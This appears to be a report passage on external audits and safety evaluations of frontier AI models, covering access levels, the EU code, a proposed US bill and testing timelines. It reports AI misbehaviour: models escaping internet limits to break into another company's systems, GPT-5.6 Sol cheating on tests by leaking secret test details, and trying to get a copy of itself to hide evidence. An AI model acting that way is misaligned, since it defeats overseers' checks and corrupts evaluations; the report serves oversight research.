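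The shortage lasted much longer. By January 2023 there were 36 designated notified bodies, and almost 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. Manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications by October 2022, and the notified bodies had issued just under 2,000 certificates. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months. Fearing that hospitals would lose devices they relied on, the EU extended the transition in March 2023, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Standards were slow too, and the Commission was still adding references to standards for the 2017 regulation in June 2026, on subjects from surgical implants to washer-disinfectors, according to the certification company DQS.

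Most AI systems will not face such a queue, because their providers assess them internally. Existing AI systems also need no new certificate unless they change, whereas the device regulation required one for tens of thousands of products already in use. But the notified bodies that assess medical devices will also assess medical AI. They will take on the AI requirements in August 2028, between the two deadlines for clearing the older devices. Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors has also warned that a revision of the device rules could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to medical AI.

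A similar queue would do more harm to software that is updated often. The design of a hip implant may stay the same for years, so a certificate that takes 15 months still applies to the implant on sale. A company that updates its software every month would have produced 15 newer versions by then. It could hold back updates until the certificate arrived, or describe them in advance so that the assessment covered them.

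Only updates that count as substantial modifications need a new assessment. If three of a company's twelve updates in a year qualified, and each assessment took six months, the company would create 18 months of assessment work every year. The notified body would fall further behind with each assessment unless it could assess several versions at once.

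## What an outside audit of a frontier model needs

A notified body starts with a list of legal requirements, a technical file and a right to demand more evidence. Outside testers of frontier models have mostly had to negotiate for the equivalent. They need a criterion to judge against, access to the model, information about how the company built and tested it, and people with the right expertise. They also need to be independent of the company, and someone must have a duty to act on their findings. More time does not make up for the lack of any of these. For example, a tester who can use only the public version of a model could spend a year on it and still not know what it can do with its safeguards removed.

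### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests the model itself, while an auditor, in the stricter sense of the word, checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. In this document, the developer states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to sell a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until filters block such requests. An evaluator measures how much the model helps. An auditor checks whether the company ran the promised test, whether it tested the version it later released, who read the result, and whether the filters were working on the day of release. The evaluator may find a dangerous ability in a model whose developer passes the audit because it handled that ability exactly as promised.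 The auditor would also find a breach if a company skipped the test, even if the evaluator found the released model harmless.

Some risks arise inside the developer's company and never show up in a test of the finished product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who sees only a model's external interface cannot examine how its developer runs internal tests.

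METR now evaluates models, in some cases in partnership with Anthropic or OpenAI, and reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether the AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm undetected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside audits of safety and security practices in an industry that faces weaker outside scrutiny than many others.

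An outside auditor can hold a company only to what its safety framework specifies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on their approach to managing risk. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, for example, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company applied some safeguards. A company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by adopting all the best practices its peers already used.

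Several developers have since published fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision. Even a precise framework can be too lenient, so confirming that a company kept its promises does not show that the promises were good enough.

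### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it.

| | AL1 | AL2 (adds to AL1) | AL3 (adds to AL2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: inputs and outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Grey-box: training on the tester's own data, output probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | White-box: full view of internal values, training towards the tester's own objective, direct access to filters |
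| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations and settings, detailed evaluation methods | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, safety datasets, rules on employees' access |
| What a tester can do | Find obvious dangers and weaknesses | Estimate abilities more precisely and stress-test safeguards | Search for hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance |
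| Main security cost | Misuse of the version that does not refuse | Clues to the model's design, and leaks of ways to defeat safeguards | Possible reconstruction of parts of the model |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 already gives testers much more than customers get. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. A "helpful-only" version, which has not had this training, removes that ambiguity. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can also reveal whether a failure came from inability or reluctance. But testers still learn only how the model responds to the inputs they try, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors,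 which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

At AL2, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that exact answer is without having to see it, though other wordings need their own calculation. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to find out what it can do when it doesn't refuse. This matters most for a model that customers will be able to fine-tune themselves.

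AL3 gives testers access to the model's internals. They can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering, and look for patterns that accompany lying or deliberate failure. They can also use gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output, to search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by guessing at prompts. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its value there was only a reasonable inference.

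A leak would do the developer more harm if testers had deeper access. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture, and with activations and gradients an attacker might recover some of its weights. A tester might also misuse a helpful-only model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or carry know-how from one client to its competitor. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface, or by having testers work on the premises. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements also help, but the developer's staff must set them up and supervise the testers.

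Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible for developers, partly because auditors in other industries handle secrets under similar safeguards. The argument is strong for AL2, where the weights never leave the company, but weaker for AL3, because a company cannot take back a stolen model.

### Information about the model

A tester who has the developer's information does not have to rediscover it. If the company discloses which dangerous topics it removed from the training data, a biologist can concentrate on testing whether the removal worked. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, may explain why it declines a task. The developer's own test results may show where the model came closest to a danger threshold.

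How much developers disclose varies widely. In one METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. That assurance has some value because a false one could embarrass the company, but METR could not check it as it could have checked a full report with transcripts. In other work, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards and described the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

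Access to a model and information about it can only partly substitute for each other. A company that fears for its trade secrets could disclose little about the training data and allow deeper testing instead. If time is short, access to output probabilities lets testers make a more precise estimate from fewer attempts. But a tester who has the complete training data and no access to the model's internals would still struggle to find a well-hidden backdoor. A tester who receives hundreds of pages of documents for a one-week evaluation will not have time to read them all.

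### What the EU code and the AEF-1 standard require

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's safety and security rules for the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues explain, evaluators who monitor a model after release must get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Where it suits the risk and the method, evaluation teams must also receive the system prompt, the document describing the model's intended behaviour, the training data, the test sets and past results. They must also have enough time, which for most evaluations means at least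 20 business days.

The code defines three standards of practice, which Charnock and colleagues match to their levels: "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3. They acknowledge that the code allows other interpretations. A developer and an evaluator who disagreed about fine-tuning access could both cite it in support. Charnock and colleagues also worked from public information, so they may have misjudged what companies already provide in private.

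Signatories to the code must also have independent external evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. A frontier developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may therefore release its model without external testing, whereas a shortage of assessors can keep face-recognition software off the EU market.

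Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic under test. An evaluator who measures how often a model refuses harmful requests might need only the finished product, while one who looks for hidden abilities would need much more access. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and that they be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. Evaluators can cite the standard when they negotiate with a developer, but the developer can still refuse.

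The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without relying on a company's goodwill, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would define these means to include the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. This would give the Commission more access than AL3 in some respects, but an evaluator hired by the company would not automatically get the same access.

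### Competence

No single organisation has the skills to test a frontier model for every danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) listed at least nine outside testers for one developer. SecureBio tested for biological risks, Pattern Labs for cyberattack risks, and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself, and government institutes in the UK and the US tested its abilities and safeguards.

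The skills testers need have also changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. To test an agent that works for hours with software tools, an evaluator has to build realistic computer systems for it to act on and work out whether a failure came from the model or from a defect in the test.

Auditing a company requires another set of people, who know how to trace a decision through emails and meeting records. Unlike notified bodies, evaluators of frontier models have relied mainly on their reputations, so newcomers to the field have little to help them decide whom to believe.

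### Independence from the developer

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) traces the independence problem to developers' control of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. Because of this control, developers can largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public gets to read.

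*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate.

In other fields, companies commonly pay their own assessors. Manufacturers pay notified bodies, and companies pay the accountants who audit their books. But an assessor who depends on a few large clients may hesitate to fail one of them. Refusing developers' money avoids this problem, but then someone else has to pay, and philanthropy has been unpredictable. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. Under the plan, the Frontier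 Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would start the fund, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

Confidentiality agreements can legitimately withhold details of how to defeat a filter, which would help an attacker, but they can also keep embarrassing results from the public. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly redacted parts of it. The company also wrote its own summary of the evaluators' main findings. Readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contained instructions for misuse or a criticism. One remedy is to give a regulator the full version to compare with the published one.

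Even an evaluator that takes no money and signs no restrictive agreement may depend on the developer for access to the next model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report has to wonder whether the company will invite it back, even if no company has ever threatened to exclude it.

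Developers have offered more access in 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions persist about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to turn the promised access to companies' operations into useful results. A company that grants access voluntarily can still choose who assesses it and what they assess.

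### Whether anyone acts on the findings

An outside evaluator of a frontier model can usually only report its findings, whereas a certifier can refuse a certificate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI had no obligation to heed the institute in any case.

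The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, attempts to measure how companies respond to such evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports to 211 adverse ones about identifiable models or developers, each of which might count as a credible hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

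Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and the action was binding in only one case.

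The study does not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious warnings they received. A developer may have fixed a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it. It may have already known about the problem, or solved it in the next round of training without crediting anyone. It may have had good reason to think the evaluator was wrong. The sample consists of published reports, so it leaves out what evaluators told companies in confidence before a release, when problems are easiest to fix.

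When an evaluation finds that a model's safeguards failed, the company usually makes no public statement linking a repair to that failure, so customers and other outsiders usually cannot check whether it was fixed. The next evaluator has to test for the same fault again, which leaves less time for new tests. For this reason, the Belfer Center team compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for responding to findings and verifying repairs. These mechanisms need not expose secrets, because a company could tell a regulator what it had fixed and let the regulator confirm it.

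### The FRONTIER Act as a complete design

A bill in the US House of Representatives covers every part of an audit, from the criterion to the follow-up. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the bill.

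The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers into three groups by size. The duties are cumulative, so the largest companies would have all of them.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
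| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests to fall into a group. A new laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion would avoid the strictest duties, no matter how capable its model was. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

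#### The yearly compliance audit

Each year, the auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and the company could have no financial interest in each other, and the company could not make payment depend on the result. The company would have to provide timely access to the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needed. It could also impose tight security, such as banning the copying of documents or requiring the auditor to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

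#### The licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. The criterion is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. This goes further than checking promises, but it is hard to apply because an assessor would have to weigh an uncertain disaster against uncertain benefits, with no figure for either. A company could also justify a considerable risk by predicting enormous benefits.

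To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods and staff qualifications for approval. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Each company would still hire its own IVO, and the bill explicitly bans payment by results only in the part about yearly audits. A company might therefore look for the most lenient licensed IVO unless the regulations prevented it.

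The threat of losing its licence would discourage an IVO from being lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. The courts would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

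An IVO could demand unredacted material and access to staff and systems, covering the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. Under the bill, the access depends on what the assessment reasonably requires, with no fixed level such as AL2. An IVO that suspected a hidden ability could argue for white-box access. It would have to include any material limits on its access in its report.

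#### Reports and corrections

The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would then have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would send the government a summary that included the IVO's opinion. It would also publish a redacted copy of the report, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplementary report.

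This procedure would supply much of the follow-up that the Belfer Center team found missing. Breaking the access or reporting rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million for one that lasted a year. The bill itself does not oblige a company to carry out an IVO's recommendations, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. A developer would not have to wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model.

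An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

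The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence came 180 days later, their deadline would fall in mid-2028. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. This would give early warning of a shortage, which the EU did not have for its notified bodies.

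Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless people record decisions as they make them and verification is truly independent. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. It does not list the records that a developer must create while training and testing a model, so an auditor might have to reconstruct a decision from whatever the company saved.

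The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Developers would have one set of rules across the country. If the federal rules on independence or corrective action were weak, a state could not require a stricter audit.

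## Where the time goes in testing a model

Even with good access and a cooperative developer, a testing team spends only part of its time running tests. METR measures how well AI models complete software tasks on their own, and one such evaluation involves about 1,000 test runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The team spends the rest of that time preparing the model, fixing faults and interpreting the results.

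### The stages of an evaluation

The first seven stages below largely follow METR's process. The last two arise when the developer has a right to review the report or is still changing the model.

1. **Connecting to the model.** For an unreleased model, the testers set up access controls and learn how its interface behaves. If the weights are public, they instead need a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of their data, because METR's test tasks are private.
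2. **Checking the tools.** The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it. If a tool breaks, the model may fail a task that it could have completed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared two testing systems on five models and found that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the older system.
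3. **Elicitation.** The testers try different scaffolds and settings on a small set of practice tasks. They keep a larger set for the scored test.
4. **Running the tasks.** METR gives the model six independent attempts at each task, with limits on the time and on the amount of text the model can process.
5. **Reading transcripts.** A transcript records what the model wrote and did in one run. METR looks for signs of cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs.
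6. **Finding faults and re-running.** Sometimes the testing system breaks down or a task turns out to be defective. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on. A repaired task needs new runs, and someone has to read those too.
7. **Writing up.** The testers settle the disputed scores, calculate the results and explain how uncertain they are.
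8. **The developer's response.** The developer may check the draft for trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but some were hard to describe without revealing the secret.
9. **Re-testing a changed checkpoint.** If the developer changes the model, the testers have to repeat at least some of the work. Some developers are exploring a shortcut, in which they test a nearby checkpoint and use automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) judged these techniques not yet reliable.

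More computing power mainly reduces the time spent on test runs, including repeats, because many can run at once. It can also let testers try several settings in parallel during elicitation, but a person still has to work out why the model failed. Connecting to the model, judging transcripts and writing the report depend on skilled staff. The developer's review takes as long as the developer's lawyers and engineers need.

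Even running the tests may be slow if the developer imposes a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a tester can send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues note that the limits on commercially available models can prevent testers from collecting enough results to reach statistical significance.

### A four-week budget

Suppose a developer gives five testers access for four weeks, the EU code's usual minimum of 20 working days. The team chooses 150 tasks and allows six attempts at each, which makes 900 runs. If each run takes 10 hours and the team can run 50 at once, the 18 batches take 180 hours, or 7.5 days of continuous running. Reading the transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 300 hours, or 7.5 eight-hour working days for five people.

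| Period | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Connect to the model, check the tools, elicitation | 5 working days |
| Friday evening of week 1 to Saturday morning of week 2 | 900 runs | 7.5 days and nights |
| Monday of week 3 to midday on Wednesday of week 4 | Read the transcripts | 7.5 working days |
| Rest of week 4 | Settle disputed scores, analyse, write up | 2.5 working days |

The plan just fits, as long as nothing goes wrong. If someone notices on the last morning of reading that a broken tool spoiled the runs for a third of the tasks, the team has to repeat 300 runs, which takes 60 hours. A rerun that starts at midday on Wednesday finishes at midnight on Friday, after the window has closed, and reading the new transcripts takes another 2.5 working days. The team must either ask for more time or report on only 100 tasks.

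The team could have reduced this risk by reading some transcripts as soon as they arrived. By Monday morning of week 2, 300 runs would have finished, and a few hours of reading might have exposed the broken tool.

A new checkpoint could disrupt the schedule more. If the developer delivers one on the Monday of week 3 and the testers spend a day checking it, a full set of runs lasts until the Tuesday evening of week 4. In the three remaining days, five people can read 360 of the 900 transcripts, with no time to write anything. They could instead repeat a third of the tasks, which takes 2.5 days of running and 2.5 working days of reading. This would fit into the window, but customers would learn less about the version they are going to use.

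With enough computing power to run 100 attempts at once, the running time falls from 7.5 days to 3.75, but the reading time stays the same. A rate limit of 50 would prevent that saving. At an assumed price of $100 a run, the original 900 runs cost $90,000, and repeating the full test on the new checkpoint costs another $90,000.

### What testers can do in one to three weeks

Charnock and colleagues compare short and long testing windows, assuming the same number of testers. In one to three weeks, a team can usually run existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and try basic prompts and simple ways around the safeguards. This can expose obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of the model's abilities. The team usually lacks the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that failed.

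With a longer window, testers can do that work and repeat their measurements often enough to reduce the effect of chance. But the developer's staff have to supervise the testers for longer, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much over 20 working days that the results no longer describe the released version.

The Frontier Model Forum gives shorter estimates, for assessments that developers mostly carry out themselves.

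| Assessment | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe | Days |
| Bottleneck | Test for a particular ability that attackers are thought to lack, such as laboratory skill | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns |
| Threat simulation | Simulate a large part of an attack, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous | No estimate, but "extremely resource intensive" |

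A relative assessment is often enough for a minor update. If the new model scores lower than one that has caused no harm, the developer has some reason to think it is safe too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that is clearly better than all its predecessors, which is the kind the public has most reason to worry about.

The two sets of estimates are compatible. A developer's own team may have its tests ready before the model arrives and can ask the people who trained it how to get its best performance. An outside team may have to spend its first week working that out. The Forum's estimates also date from April 2025, and models can now work for much longer on a single task.

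### Why tests are getting longer

At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, researchers told The Information that models could now work on a task for hours or days, so evaluating them could take as long. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said there that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. He thinks evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

In the four-week example, runs of 40 hours instead of 10 would take 30 days, which is longer than the window. Running 200 at once would cut that to a little over eight days. However, adding computers would not produce the first result in less than 40 hours, because each step in a run depends on the outcome of the one before. If a task takes a week, a fault that appears on the sixth day wastes six days.

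Testers also need to know how long people take to do the same work. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the expert time at which that chance falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

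The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Longer tasks make human comparisons slow and expensive. *Time Horizon 1.1* included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Ten specialists working 40 hours a week would need eight weeks.

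Saving money on human comparisons makes the results less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Testers can collect human times before a new model arrives and reuse them for many models, so this work need not take up any of the testing window. But the METR researcher warned that models may master a new benchmark before its makers finish it.

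In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

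### A trial that took eight weeks

Answering some questions about misuse requires people to do physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory techniques that someone would need to make a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

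The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without. The models may still have been useful, but too few people in either group succeeded to tell. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the actual rates were 5% and 7%. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

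More computing power would not have shortened the trial much. To pass the cell task, for example, participants had to keep their cells alive and multiplying through three transfers to new containers. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or even longer periods.

The models available to participants also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added six weeks after the start and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. A developer could have seen the results before publication, but to have them before release, it would still have had to hold back a finished model for at least two months.

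The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests running such trials periodically and applying the results to similar models. This spreads the cost of each trial over several models and takes the trial out of the release schedule. It works less well when a new model is much more capable than those in the last trial, because the old result is then weak evidence about the new model.

Trials of computer work can be much quicker. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training AI models, using one of two Anthropic models. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This was a pilot, but a developer could fit a trial of that length into a testing window.

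### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of judging results

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its agent software. METR ran the model on its usual software tasks but could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated so often.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

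| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might be able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

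Running the same tests on more computers would mostly have produced more runs of the same kind. To get a clearer answer, testers could fix the flawed tasks, forbid the cheating more explicitly and rerun the tests. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. People who understand the tasks would have to rewrite and check them, and the new runs would then need their own review.

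METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own evidence, which outside evaluators are supposed to check.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions at their request. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

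### Whether automation can shorten the work

People often respond to complaints about short testing windows by saying that AI can do more of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum expects automation to help streamline assessments, and METR already uses it to read transcripts. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer examined GPT-5's reasoning during METR's evaluation and caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

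If an automated reviewer in the four-week example flagged 135 of the 900 transcripts as suspicious, reading those would take 45 hours. Reading a tenth of the other 765 to look for missed cases would take about 26 more. Five people could finish in less than two working days instead of 7.5, leaving more than a week for repairs or a new checkpoint.

That calculation assumes the reviewer misses very little. A tester who reads a tenth of the unflagged transcripts would probably notice a common kind of cheating but could easily miss a rare one. METR also worries that future models may learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

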